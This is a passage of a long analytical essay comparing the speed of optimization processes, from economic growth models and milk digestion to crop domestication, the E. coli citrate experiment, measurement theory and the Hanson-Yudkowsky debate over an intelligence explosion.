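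The model also does poorly on the distant past. When Roodman included data back to 1,000,000 BC, the fitted equation gave humanity a 98% chance of never taking off. Of 99 simulated histories, one grew explosively and the others dwindled. He prefers to start in 10,000 BC, partly because by then language had changed how people share ideas. This reasoning implies at least one transition of the kind Hanson describes.

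### Steps or a curve

The two readings disagree most about the farming era. In Hanson's model, the farming economy grows at a constant rate for thousands of years, while in Roodman's equation the growth rate rises throughout. In De Long's figures, the economy was about 25 times larger between 1000 and 1500 AD than between 5000 and 1000 BC. With a scale effect of 0.55, it should have grown about six times as fast in the later period, but it grew only 1.6 times as fast, and the rates in between show no clear trend. This favours Hanson, to the extent that such rough figures can be trusted.

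The curve fits better after 1500. The growth rate rose from 0.37% to 1.9% to 3.7% over successive periods, which Hanson can match only by adding an unexplained term or assuming a transition that lasts centuries. But Roodman's equation still underestimates growth during the first century of the industrial revolution.

In Hanson's comparison, the four-term sum missed the data by 1.8% on average, and the best simple acceleration curve missed by 10%. But the sum has eight adjustable parameters and the curve has three, so some of the sum's better fit was guaranteed. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, also challenged the view that growth accelerated continuously. Roodman replied that the tests are evidence against a scale effect of exactly 1, but not against every scale effect above 0.

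### Growth by equal steps

Both sides measure growth in percentages. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) argues that this is the wrong unit for productivity, the amount of output an economy gets from given quantities of labour and capital. If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year, reaching 2 in 1987. That yearly step was 2.5% of the total in 1947 but only 1.25% in 1987. At a constant 2.5% a year, productivity would have reached 5.9 by 2019, but equal steps put it at 2.8.

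To test this, they fitted both kinds of growth to data from 1947 to 1983 and used each to predict the years up to 2019. The model with constant percentage growth predicted too much growth, while the model with equal steps came close to the actual figures. Across 23 countries, the percentage model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30% to 60% larger than the other model's. It takes at least ten years of forecasts to tell the two apart, because a gentle exponential curve looks almost straight over a short period.

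The size of the step occasionally changes. In the United States it more than tripled between the 1920s and 1950, after factories and homes widely adopted electricity. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) used British incomes and found earlier changes in the late 1600s and around 1830. These changes resemble Hanson's transitions but are closer together and much smaller.

If productivity grows in equal steps, a doubling time describes it only at one date, as with corn yields. Growth in equal steps is also hard to reconcile with continuous acceleration. Over 90 years the American economy grew enormously while its yearly step in productivity stayed about the same, as if the scale effect on productivity were −1. This does not directly contradict the trends in total output, which also grows when there are more workers and machines.

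### Does output measure optimization?

Total output depends on both the quality of designs and the number of copies. If a country doubles its farmland and farmers without changing its methods, its output doubles even though nobody has designed anything new. Some of the growth in the hunting era came from people spreading into empty continents, which required some new skills but also a lot of repetition.

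Dividing output by population removes the growth that comes from having more people, but it also removes most of the growth that comes from invention. In De Long's estimates, average income only doubled between 1,000,000 BC and 1800, although farming, writing, metalworking and ocean-going ships were all invented in that period. These inventions mostly fed more people instead of making each person richer. Total output therefore overstates invention because it includes expansion, while income per person understates it. Productivity is a closer measure of skill, but economists can estimate it only where there are records of work and capital, which for the United States means from 1890 onward.

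Economic output also can't be measured for the time before there were people to buy anything. Evolved traits such as eyes have no price, so placing natural selection on this scale requires a substitute such as brain size, and the size of the jump to humans then depends on the substitute.

Output responds late even to modern inventions. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, cites the economist Paul David's study of the dynamo. Factories had been laid out around a central engine that drove the machines through belts, and electricity brought large gains only when manufacturers redesigned the factories. In the United States this happened after about 1914, more than thirty years after the first public power stations opened. Science may have taken longer still to affect output. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world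 output was doubling about once a century. In the four-term fit, the growth mode with a 15-year doubling time did not dominate the economy until 1903.

AI may be going through a similar delay. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, describes a "J-curve", in which technology advances before measured productivity does because companies first have to reorganize. Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that a Stanford researcher publicly declared the delay over in February 2026, after productivity growth doubled in 2025. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November, the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

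Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock-market boom. These figures reflect spending on AI rather than what AI produces, so output would have risen by the same amount if the data centres had turned out to be useless. In the same month, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. Both estimates can be right, because output in 2026 depends mainly on technologies that companies had already reorganized themselves to use.

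## Comparing two processes on the same problem

A scale that suits one optimization process usually fits another badly. Measures based on price don't apply to eyes, for example, and measures based on genomes don't apply to factories. One way around this is to choose a problem that two processes have both solved, agree on what counts as a solution, and compare how long each took. This doesn't require ranking their methods or measuring either process in bits. If one thief drills open a safe in ten minutes and another takes an hour to open the same model by listening to the lock, the first is six times as fast.

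Comparing the speed of two processes also requires a measure of time and a starting point for each process. Natural selection and culture rarely start on a problem at the same moment, and there may be no evidence of when either began.

### Milk in Europe

Babies produce lactase, an enzyme that breaks down lactose, the sugar in milk. Most people stop producing it during childhood, and fresh milk can then give them cramps and diarrhoea. Culture and biological evolution have each produced a solution. People ferment milk into cheese or yoghurt, which contain less lactose, and some populations have evolved genetic variants that keep adults producing lactase. About a third of people alive today have this ability, called lactase persistence, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*.

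*Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (Evershed et al., 2022) dates both the use of milk and the spread of the gene variant that lets adults digest it easily. Pots absorb fat from their contents, and the carbon in milk fat differs measurably from the carbon in body fat. The study compiled 6,899 animal-fat residues from 554 sites, the oldest from about 7000 BC, and found that milk use was widespread from the arrival of farming almost everywhere except Greece. In published DNA from 1,786 prehistoric people, the earliest person with the variant lived around 4700–4600 BC, and the variant became common only by about 2000 BC. People therefore used milk for some 5,000 years before many of them could digest it easily as adults.

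Lactase persistence spread quickly by the standards of natural selection. It is the most strongly selected single-gene trait of the past 10,000 years in Europe and several other regions. The curve that Evershed and colleagues fitted to all their regions together implies a selective advantage of 1.1% to 1.7% per generation of 28 years. At that rate, a rare variant takes about 1,150 to 1,800 years to double its share of the population.

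The cultural solution is harder to time. The ages at which herders slaughtered sheep and goats suggest that milking began at about the same time as herding, in the ninth millennium BC, but dates this old are too imprecise to tell a decade from several centuries. Assuming the gene took 6,000 years from the start of herding to become common, culture was 12 times as fast if herders took 500 years to start using milk and 120 times as fast if they took 50.

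We can infer little about speed from the order of events. The gene for digesting milk in adulthood gives no advantage until adults consume milk, so the cultural change had to come first, however slow it was.

The two solutions may not have solved the same problem, since people can evidently get food from milk with or without lactase persistence. Among 333,000 British adults, 92% of those without lactase persistence mainly drink ordinary cows' milk, compared with 93% of those with it. Milk consumption in China has risen more than 25-fold in five decades, although few Chinese adults have the gene for it. *Precision nutrition across climates* notes that Central Asian herders also consume a lot of dairy without the gene.

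Evershed and colleagues also found that the amount of milk people used in each time and place explained the gene's spread no better than constant selection did. Compared with constant selection, the DNA data were 689 times as probable if selection was stronger when populations fluctuated, a sign of famine, and 284 times as probable if it was stronger where settlements were dense, a sign of disease. They propose that diarrhoea from milk, usually mild, could kill people who were already starving or ill. Population swings and settlement density are only indirect signs of famine and disease, and the amount of sunlight also predicted the gene's spread better than constant selection did. But if the proposal is right, culture and selection solved different problems, getting food from milk and surviving its effects in bad years, so the 5,000-year gap does not measure how much longer selection took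 to solve the same problem.

### Crops and wild plants

Wild plants and domesticated crops both change genetically from one generation to the next, but people influence which crop seeds grow. If this selection speeds up genetic change, crops should have changed faster than wild species when both are measured on the same scale, such as haldanes (standard deviations per generation).

The ears of wild cereals shatter when ripe and scatter their grain. Harvesters tend to collect grain from the ears that hold together, and if they sow some of it, the next crop shatters less. Archaeologists can follow the change because threshing leaves a different scar on a grain than natural shedding does. The remains of wheat and barley show that the change took about 3,000 years, according to *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication* (Allaby, Stevens and colleagues, 2017). Biologists had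 expected this selection to be strong enough to domesticate a cereal within 20 to 200 years.

A rough calculation shows how weak the selection must have been. For a cereal that mostly fertilizes itself and grows once a year, the time for a variant to rise from 1% to 99% of the crop is about

years = 2 ln(99) / s ≈ 9.2 / s

where s is the variant's advantage. An advantage of 10% gives about 90 years, and an advantage of 0.3% gives about 3,000. For rice, Allaby and colleagues estimate an advantage of around 0.1% before 5500 BC and above 0.3% between 5000 and 4500 BC, after which it fell again.

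Selection was weak or even reversed at times, possibly because farmers left fields fallow, harvested in different ways and added wild grain to their stores. Evidence from Cyprus gives some support to the role of wild grain. Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2014) report in *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication* that the grain size of einkorn, an early wheat, increased at 0.06 haldanes there but only 0.006 on the mainland. They suggest that the island crop may have changed faster because it was cut off from wild einkorn, or because it descended from only a few plants.

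Purugganan and Fuller (2011) made the first systematic comparison of crops with wild species in *Archaeological data reveal slow rates of evolution during plant domestication*. They measured shattering and seed size in 11 species from 60 archaeological sites. The crops changed no faster than wild species, and in some cases significantly more slowly. Fuller and colleagues later added more crops and again found rates generally similar to those in the wild, which average about 0.03 haldanes.

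Short studies give higher rates of evolution than long ones. When domesticated and wild species are compared, the wild rates come largely from modern studies, while domestication lasted for centuries or millennia. In China, melon seeds grew by about 22% in 500 years, a rate of 0.0073 haldanes, or a quarter of the wild average. With one generation a year, that adds up to about 3.6 standard deviations. In Gingerich's survey of fossils, the typical change was about one standard deviation, whether it took a hundred generations or a million, so the melons changed several times as much as a wild species typically does in 500 generations. The difference may come partly from the choice of cases, because archaeologists look for crops whose seeds grew. Even so, the finding that human selectors did not speed up evolution is weaker than a direct comparison of the rates suggests.

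Domesticated and wild animals can be compared over more similar periods. Geiger and Sánchez-Villagra (2018), in *Similar rates of morphological evolution in domesticated and wild pigs and dogs*, measured how skulls changed within historical times. Most skull dimensions changed no faster in domesticated breeds than in wild populations, even though breeders have selected strongly for skull shape in some dogs.

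Researchers also dispute when domestication was complete. *When half is more than the whole* argues that seed growth belongs to the later improvement of crops and is not a reliable sign of domestication, and that researchers should reconsider how they classify ancient grains as shattering or non-shattering. If these criticisms are right, the 3,000 years may include much change from before or after the step that researchers meant to time.

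### Citrate in the *E. coli* experiments

In the third case, the problem, the process and the strain of organism are the same, and only the set-up differs. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The liquid also contains much more citrate, another possible food, because it still follows a recipe from 1950. *E. coli* has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but normally switches it on only when there is no oxygen.

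*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that after about 31,500 generations, a copying accident in one population placed a second copy of a gene for taking up citrate next to a switch that works in oxygen. The mutants could use a little citrate. By 33,000 generations, about 15 years into the experiment, their descendants could use all of it and had taken over most of the population. None of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability after more than 60,000 generations.

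Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, made citrate far more valuable to the bacteria. In some flasks it was the only food. In others the bacteria also had enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth, but the researchers waited a week before moving them to fresh liquid, so cells that could use citrate could keep growing for days while the others starved. The team obtained 46 independent mutants, most of them within about two months.

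The flasks with weekly transfers and the same amount of citrate as in Lenski's experiment allow the closest comparison:

| Strain and set-up | Cultures that evolved citrate use | Time allowed or taken |
|---|---|---|
| Lenski's ancestral strain, moved daily | 1 of 12 | about 15 years |
| Lenski's ancestral strain, moved weekly | 6 of 12 | 9 weeks |
| *E. coli* B, a close relative, moved weekly | 4 of 12 | 9 weeks |
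| *E. coli* K-12, another laboratory strain, moved weekly | 15 of 16 | 9 weeks |

Five of the six successes with Lenski's strain were in flasks with glycerol. The sixth was in a liquid equivalent to Lenski's own and took 63 days, or about 50 generations. That was about 90 times as fast as Lenski's experiment in days and about 600 times as fast in generations. The ratios differ because the bacteria in the weekly flasks spent most of their time not dividing. None of the six could use citrate fully, so the right comparison is with the weak citrate users in Lenski's experiment at 31,500 generations.

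The two sides disagree about why Lenski's bacteria took so long. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, attribute this to the set-up and a defect in the strain. They estimate that one cell in 100,000 gains the ability to import citrate when oxygen is present. Lenski's strain also has a broken gene that stops it recovering succinate, which the cell gives up in exchange for citrate. Only about one cell in a billion has a mutation that gets round this. The chance of both is about one in 10¹⁴, which they say is roughly the number of cells that Lenski's experiment had produced by then. The first step corresponds to about 17 bits and the second to about 30.

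This calculation may explain the wait for full use, but not the wait for weak use, which needs only the first step. At one cell in 100,000, weak users must have arisen repeatedly during the 15 years. Van Hofwegen and colleagues think the daily transfers kept eliminating them. Carrying extra copies of the gene reduces fitness, and the mutants had only a brief advantage between the glucose running out and the next transfer.

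Leon and colleagues tested this more directly by inserting the active gene into bacteria frozen at different stages of the experiment. In the original ancestor, the gene raised fitness by about 1%, but other mutations gave bigger advantages, so their carriers took over first. In the main line of descent between 10,000 and 20,000 generations, it lowered fitness by about 5%. By 29,000 generations it raised fitness by about 2.4%, and the competing mutations had become less valuable. Weak citrate users could then survive long enough for a further mutation to improve their citrate use.

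Another result favours a historical explanation. When researchers restarted the experiment from frozen samples, citrate use evolved again only in bacteria from 20,000 generations or later. If the wait had been due only to chance, samples from every stage should have been equally likely to evolve it. A later account from Lenski's side, *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, attributes part of the change to bacteria adapting to feed on acetate, a waste product of other bacteria.

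The two explanations are largely compatible. When citrate is almost the only food, cells that use it weakly have a huge advantage whatever other mutations they carry, so the population's history hardly matters. When there is fresh glucose every day, their advantage is so small that their survival depends on that history.

Mutation and selection took about 600 times as many generations in one set-up as in another. That gap, within a single process, is larger than the one Boyd and colleagues report between two processes, with culture changing traits about 50 times as fast as genes do. A ratio of 50 could come entirely from differences in how strongly the circumstances rewarded solving the problem in each case.

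### Which problems the comparison can include

The speeds of two processes can be compared directly only on problems that both have solved. No species has evolved a way to reach the Moon, and no engineer has built a machine that grows from a single fertilized egg, so neither problem gives a ratio to calculate. Leaving out such problems removes the most lopsided cases in both directions, so an average over the rest would make the processes look more alike than they are.

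Counting only successes also makes each process look faster than it is. Lenski's experiment is unusual in that we know about the failures. If we had only the successful population, we would say that citrate use takes about 31,500 generations. Including eleven populations that went at least 60,000 generations without it gives

31,500 + 11 × 60,000 ≈ 690,000 generations

for one success, or 22 times as long. This assumes that success was equally likely in every generation, which Leon and colleagues' results contradict, but the correction would be large on most other assumptions too. Archaeologists can't make a similar correction for domestication, because a plant that people cultivated for centuries without changing it looks like a wild plant.

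The fastest successful domestications can also be missing from the data. People in the Balsas region of Mexico were already growing non-shattering maize 8,700 years ago, and Fuller and colleagues report no sequence of remains that records the change from its wild ancestor. If that change took only a century, archaeologists would probably find wild plants and then domesticated maize, with no intermediate remains to calculate a rate from. Crops grown from cuttings, such as bananas and many tubers, also leave few remains that show how they changed. The crops with measured rates may therefore be the ones that changed slowly.

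Finally, one process may use a solution that the other found. Leon and colleagues gave 25 strains a weak ability to use citrate by inserting a gene arrangement modelled on the one that had evolved in Lenski's flask. Researchers can do this in far less than 15 years, but that doesn't tell us how long they would have taken to find the arrangement themselves.

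## Whether a ratio of speeds means anything across a transition

When two processes have solved the same problem, we can divide one time by the other. But most claims that one process is many times faster than another compare different kinds of work, such as a genome gaining bits and a village gaining tools. Ratios like these can depend on the choice of scale. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* gives the example of a weather forecaster who says that a day at 40 degrees Fahrenheit is twice as warm as a day at 20. In Celsius, the two days are at about 4 and −7 degrees, so the ratio is no longer two.

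### A test for ratios

Measurement theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what numbers can represent, has a test for such statements. Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, held that a statement about measured quantities is meaningful only if no allowed change of scale can change whether it is true. "The sun's mass is greater than a million" fails because its truth depends on the unit. "The sun's mass is at least ten times the earth's" passes because changing from kilograms to pounds multiplies both masses by the same number. In a later version, which *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* quotes from Roberts, every scale in the statement may change. A speed involves two scales, one for the amount of change and one for time.

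The changes allowed depend on the type of scale. Houle, Pélabon and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement and Meaning in Biology*, list these types among others:

| Type of scale | Allowed changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any that keep the order | social dominance |
| Interval | multiply by a constant, then add a constant | dates |
| Log-interval | raise to a power, then multiply by a constant | body size |
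| Ratio | multiply by a constant | length, duration |
| Absolute | none | probability |

Duration is on a ratio scale, so a ratio of speeds is meaningful if the changing quantity is on an interval scale. If the temperature rose 10 degrees Fahrenheit this morning and 5 yesterday morning, it rose twice as fast this morning. That is also true in Celsius, because the arbitrary zero cancels when we subtract.

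On an ordinal scale, which only ranks things, we may not even be able to say which of two speeds is greater. In an example from Suppes, a psychologist divides test scores by age, although the scores only rank people. A seven-year-old scores 3 and a twelve-year-old scores 7, so the older child has more points per year of age, 0.58 against 0.43. Changing the 3 to a 6 keeps the children in the same order, but now the younger child has more points per year, 0.86 against 0.58.

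Averages of rankings have the same problem. *Measurement theory and paleobiology* (Voje, Saulsbury and colleagues, 2023) compares two sets of 30 fossil trilobites. One has 11 small, 13 medium and 6 large specimens, and the other has 14, 8 and 8. The first set has the higher average if small, medium and large are scored as 0, 1 and 2, but the second does if they are scored as 0, 10 and 100. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before would have this weakness if the index behind it only ranked models.

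Some comparisons are still meaningful on an ordinal scale. Suppose two workshops start with the same poor jar, and judges grade their jars from 1 to 6 at the end of each year. One workshop gets grades of 3, 5 and 6, and the other gets 2, 3 and 5. If we renumber the grades but keep their order, the first workshop is still ahead every year, although the size of its lead can change. It also reached grade 5 in two years instead of three. That ratio of 1.5 stays the same because we use the grade only to decide when to stop timing.

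A statement can pass the test and still be false. Voje and colleagues give the example of the claim that an adult mouse is heavier than an adult elephant, which is meaningful in any unit.

### Choosing a clock

Converting years to seconds multiplies every duration by the same number, but converting years to generations does not, because a beetle's generation may be one year and a human's 25. "Culture is 40 times faster per year" can therefore be meaningful, while "culture is 40 times faster" is incomplete, like the sun's mass given without a unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes operationalism, the view that the procedure for measuring a quantity shapes what the quantity means. On this view, speed per year and speed per generation could be different quantities, even though both are called speed.

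Suppose wasps attack both a population of a million beetles and a village of 100 people. The beetles take 1,000 years, at one generation a year, to evolve a shell that keeps out the sting. The villagers take 25 years and 10,000 attempts to develop a leather garment that does the same. At about 2 watts per kilogram, the beetles, which weigh a tenth of a gram each, use 200 watts in total, while the villagers use about 10,000.

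| Clock | Beetles | Village | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1,000 | 25 | village, 40 times |
| Generations | 1,000 | 1 | village, 1,000 times |
| Trials (births or attempts) | 1 billion | 10,000 | village, 100,000 times |
| Energy, in kilowatt-years | 200 | 250 | beetles, 1.25 times |

The energy figure also depends on what we include. If we count only the villagers' brains, at about 20 watts each, the village uses 50 kilowatt-years and is four times as fast as the beetles. A fair comparison would then count only the energy used by the part of the beetles that does the evolving, but there is no such part.

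*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, 2012) treats intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. This corrects for waste, but time, energy and trials are different resources, and the formula gives no way to add them up. A company can add labour to electricity because both have prices, but the resources evolution uses have none. Without prices, we can rank two processes only when one uses less of every resource. The village would be ahead on any weighting of the four clocks if its garment had taken less energy, but the size of its lead would still depend on the weights.

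Computation may seem a more neutral clock, since both brains and computers perform it. In a 2020 report on forecasting AI, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ operations. She assumed that for about a billion years, roughly 10²¹ animals were alive at a time, most of them tiny, such as nematode worms, and that each performed about 10⁴ operations per second. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years. If the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived each thought for that long, they performed about 10³⁵ operations, a millionth of the evolutionary total.

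Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, or about 1/3,000 of a billion years. Measuring by computation instead of years therefore makes people look about 300 times faster relative to evolution. This result depends on estimating computation the same way for worms and people. *Living Together* put the human brain at 10¹⁸ operations per second, which would remove the whole advantage unless the same method also gave a higher figure for worms.

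It is also unclear whether the worms' computation should count as part of evolution's. A worm's nerves help it find food, but none of what they compute enters its genes. Selection depends only on how many offspring the worm leaves. Cotra's figure makes sense as an estimate of the computation needed to rerun evolution on a computer, which would have to simulate the worms. Even for that purpose, it covers only nervous systems, not the bodies, weather and predators that also affected which worms bred.

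*Energy rate density as a complexity metric and evolutionary driver* (2011), by the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, proposes another measure based on energy, the power flowing through a system divided by the system's mass. In watts per kilogram, it is about 0.0002 for the Sun, 2 for animals, 15 for the human brain and 50 for modern society. Chaisson interprets the rise as growing complexity over the history of the universe. The ratios are meaningful, since power and mass are both on ratio scales. But a 2,000-watt kettle that weighs 2 kilograms when full scores 1,000, 20 times as much as society. The measure takes no account of what the energy achieves, so it doesn't measure how fast a process finds good designs.

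### Selection, preference and truth

The wasp example assumes that the beetles and the villagers wanted the same thing. Usually the processes rank outcomes differently. Selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, people have more varied preferences, and scientists try to find out what is true. Suppose the villagers choose the most soothing of eight fever remedies. Ranked by comfort, it is the best of eight and scores 3 bits. If it is the fifth best at keeping children alive, it scores 0.7 bits by selection's ranking. If the theory behind it is the least accurate of the eight, it scores 0 bits by the scientists' ranking.

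If we score each process by its own ranking of outcomes, the score depends on how finely that ranking distinguishes between them. If a potter is equally happy with any jar that holds water, the rarity of such jars limits how many bits the potter can score. Selection can distinguish between two beetles whose numbers of offspring differ by a fraction of a percent, so a well-adapted beetle can score more bits than the jar even if the jar was just as hard to make.

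Counting copies instead of bits doesn't solve this. In a 2008 post reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky describes a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy. It replaces the old kind, and because prey is limited, the total number of wolves can fall. Selection has succeeded, but a measure based on population would show a decline. Better weapons can likewise reduce the number of people. Yudkowsky therefore prefers to measure how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one after circumstances change.

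### Dividing the credit

Natural selection built the brains that culture depends on, so some of culture's speed may be due to selection. Suppose people with skills learned from earlier generations come up with 100 useful designs in a century. People without those skills would come up with 5, and chimpanzees would come up with none, whatever anyone tried to teach them. Removing the skills loses 95 designs, and removing the human brain loses all 100. These losses add up to 195, so they cannot both be shares of the same 100 designs.

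One way to divide the credit is by historical order. Brains came first and get 5, and culture gets 95. Yudkowsky's suggestion to try telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment puts the brain last, which gives it all 100. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages over the possible orders and gives the brain 52.5 and culture 47.5. Each method is consistent, but no fact about brains or culture makes one of them correct.

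This choice at most halves culture's speed, unless we give the brain nearly all the credit. How much of the brain's evolution we include in the time matters more. The programmer's hundred-part machine took an afternoon if we count only the programmer's work, or an afternoon plus two million years if we include the period when the human brain expanded rapidly. If we divide those two million years among the 100 billion people who have ever lived, each person's share is about ten minutes. Any of these could be the right time, depending on whether we want to know how long the next program will take or how long it took to get programs at all.

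Culture is also partly responsible for the recent effects of selection. The gene for digesting milk in adulthood became useful only because people had begun to keep animals for milk.

### Yudkowsky's graph

Yudkowsky avoids these problems by not using time as the horizontal axis. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, a version of the June 2008 post, proposes plotting the optimization power put in against the optimized products that come out. The optimizing process itself usually hardly changes. Evolution produced cats and butterflies without either changing how selection works, and modern scientists have much the same brain as the first farmers. Yudkowsky calls this unchanging part a protected meta level.

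For example, suppose that selection supplies one unit of optimization power a year, and that every 100 units doubles the complexity of a design. Complexity then doubles every century. If a new process supplies 50 units a year, complexity doubles every two years. The trend breaks when we plot complexity against years, but both processes lie on the same line when we plot it against power. Yudkowsky argues that plotting against years works only within an era, when each year supplies the same amount of power.

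The June post used this to criticize Hanson's forecast that output might double every month or so after the next great innovation. The innovation could be a series of drugs that each add five IQ points, or an AI that rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky guessed that the drugs would shorten the doubling time to about seven years and that the AI would easily shorten it to less than a month, so one forecast could not fit both. Hanson replied that the forecast was an average over what the next innovation might be, and did not imply that every innovation would have the same effect.

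A self-improving AI would be different because its products would include its own ability to design. If a product improves by 2% for each unit of power, one unit a year doubles it every 35 years. If power instead rises in proportion to the product, growth follows von Foerster's equation for population and reaches infinity after 50 years. Yudkowsky says the analogy is good for qualitative predictions at best.

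Improvements might also become harder to find, so that each one needs far more power than the last. Yudkowsky (2013) replies in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that human evolution shows no sign of this, because getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He acknowledges that this comparison is greatly simplified. It also uses years as a stand-in for the power of selection, which is reasonable only if selection was about equally strong throughout.

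That assumption is doubtful. In another 2008 post, Yudkowsky broke down the speed of optimization into the resources available, how efficiently the process uses them, and how many good designs lie close to the current one. He guessed that evolution speeds up with the logarithm of population size, up to a point, so a population that grew from 10,000 animals to a million would evolve 1.5 times as fast. Hledík and colleagues' upper limit on the information that selection can add is proportional to population size, so it would rise 100-fold. An upper limit is not an actual speed, but the gap shows how little anyone knows about the power axis. We can't plot real data from selection, brains and computers on Yudkowsky's graph without a unit of power that covers all three.

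Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* proposes that researchers write down exact curves for the returns on investing in better thinking, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out. The paper illustrates why the curves matter with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes, a slow rate that was possible only because some neutrons are released after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to reach 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could calculate this difference in advance, but no one could have predicted it from the earlier readings alone.

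### Hanson's reply

Hanson prefers growth rates because data on them exist. In the debate book, he says that thousands of researchers have spent decades testing economists' ideas about growth on real economies, whereas Yudkowsky's theory was new and untested. In his post *Test Near, Apply Far*, he argues that it is easy to invent concepts that seem to explain distant events, so we should first test them on events close to us, where we know a lot.

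Hanson also asked how Yudkowsky tells the object level from the meta level, since the theory depends on the distinction. Yudkowsky had named cells, DNA and sex as inventions that changed how evolution works, but in a later post he was less sure about cells and DNA. Sex clearly qualifies, because it adds recombination and mating to the cycle of mutation and selection. Cells don't quite change the cycle, and he wrote that whether to count them seemed "like a matter of taste". DNA might count because it opened up so many new designs, but by that standard a big enough object-level invention would also be a meta-level one.

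Hanson tried to test the theory on history. He took it to predict that the biggest speed-ups came from natural selection and human culture, followed by cells, sex, writing and science. He then listed five landmarks in the fossil record:

| Landmark | Billions of years ago |
|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 |
| Thread-like bacteria | 3.5 |
| Single-celled organisms with a nucleus | 1.8 |
| Sexual reproduction in such organisms | 1.1 |
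| Animals | 0.6 |

At most two of the five transitions are the kind of meta-level invention Yudkowsky had in mind. Hanson finds speed-ups of similar size for the arrival of humans, farming and industry in the recent record. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers. Scientific thinking also appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guesses that industry needed networks of specialists, which a small economy could not support.

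Yudkowsky answered that it had not occurred to him to count farming as a major innovation. He said farming fed perhaps a hundred times as many people, and its surpluses then supported cities and specialists, who invented writing. Farming therefore increased the resources going into optimization without changing the brain. He also denied that his theory ranks inventions by how meta they are. He said meta-level changes are rare, and an ordinary invention can have a huge effect if it makes many others possible. Hanson agreed that an invention's effect depends on much more than whether it is meta.

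This defence makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. If a big speed-up can come from a meta-level change, more resources or a rich supply of new designs, almost any pattern in the fossil record would fit the theory. Yudkowsky conceded that it is difficult to derive predictions about fossils from the theory, and compared this to the trouble biologists have in predicting how sexual reproduction should have affected the number of species.

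Hanson's measure can mislead when the quantity being measured changes. Measuring animals by volume instead of length triples the growth rates of any two species, so the ratio between them stays the same. But if we switch from length to volume halfway through history, growth seems to triple at that moment. Hanson's comparison of animals with hunters makes this kind of switch, from brain size to population, and no fixed power converts one into the other. His ratio between hunting and farming avoids this problem because it uses world output for both, though it still depends on the fit.

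Yudkowsky gives an example of judging by past rates in *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a dialogue in which two observers who have seen evolution but never intelligence argue about the first humans. When one predicts that brains will outdo natural selection, the other asks whether that means a speed advantage of about 50%, and doubts that brains have any advantage. The first expects a speed advantage of three orders of magnitude, and suggests that a billion years later brains might design a machine with a thousand parts in only ten years. A reader replied that the dialogue shows that such a leap is possible but not how probable it is, and Yudkowsky agreed that it proved nothing.

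In the debate, Yudkowsky also asked Hanson which concepts tested before humans existed would have predicted human intelligence. Hanson accepted that there may not have been enough evidence to predict it. That limits his rule, but it doesn't make untested concepts more reliable.

Hanson and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team invented the computer mouse and demonstrated it in 1968, along with hypertext and videoconferencing, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, so a small group that improves its own tools is unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky was astonished that Hanson compared a mouse to a larger prefrontal cortex. In his view, the loop of self-improvement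 was never complete because the tools didn't improve the brains of the engineers who designed them.

### Two graphs of the same chips

Chip-making is one case where we can draw both graphs. In *Underconstrained Abstractions*, another post in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Yudkowsky asks whether Moore's law describes chip progress as a function of time, of investment or of researchers' thinking. The record alone can't settle this, because all three grew together. He suggests imagining that the researchers had run on the latest chips, and finds it absurd to think that chips would still have improved on the same schedule.

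The figures of Bloom and colleagues let us calculate what might have happened. Transistors per chip grew by 35% a year, while the number of researchers grew by about 7% a year. Against time, this is steady growth. Against research effort, it shows diminishing returns, because the researchers had to grow about a fifth as fast as the chips to keep progress constant. We can write this as

growth rate = c × R / A^0.2

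where A is the number of transistors on a chip, R is research effort and c is a constant. If researchers had sped up in proportion to A, R would be proportional to A, and the growth rate would rise as A^0.8. Each doubling would take about 57% as long as the last. Starting from a two-year doubling time, the formula reaches infinity in about three and a half years.

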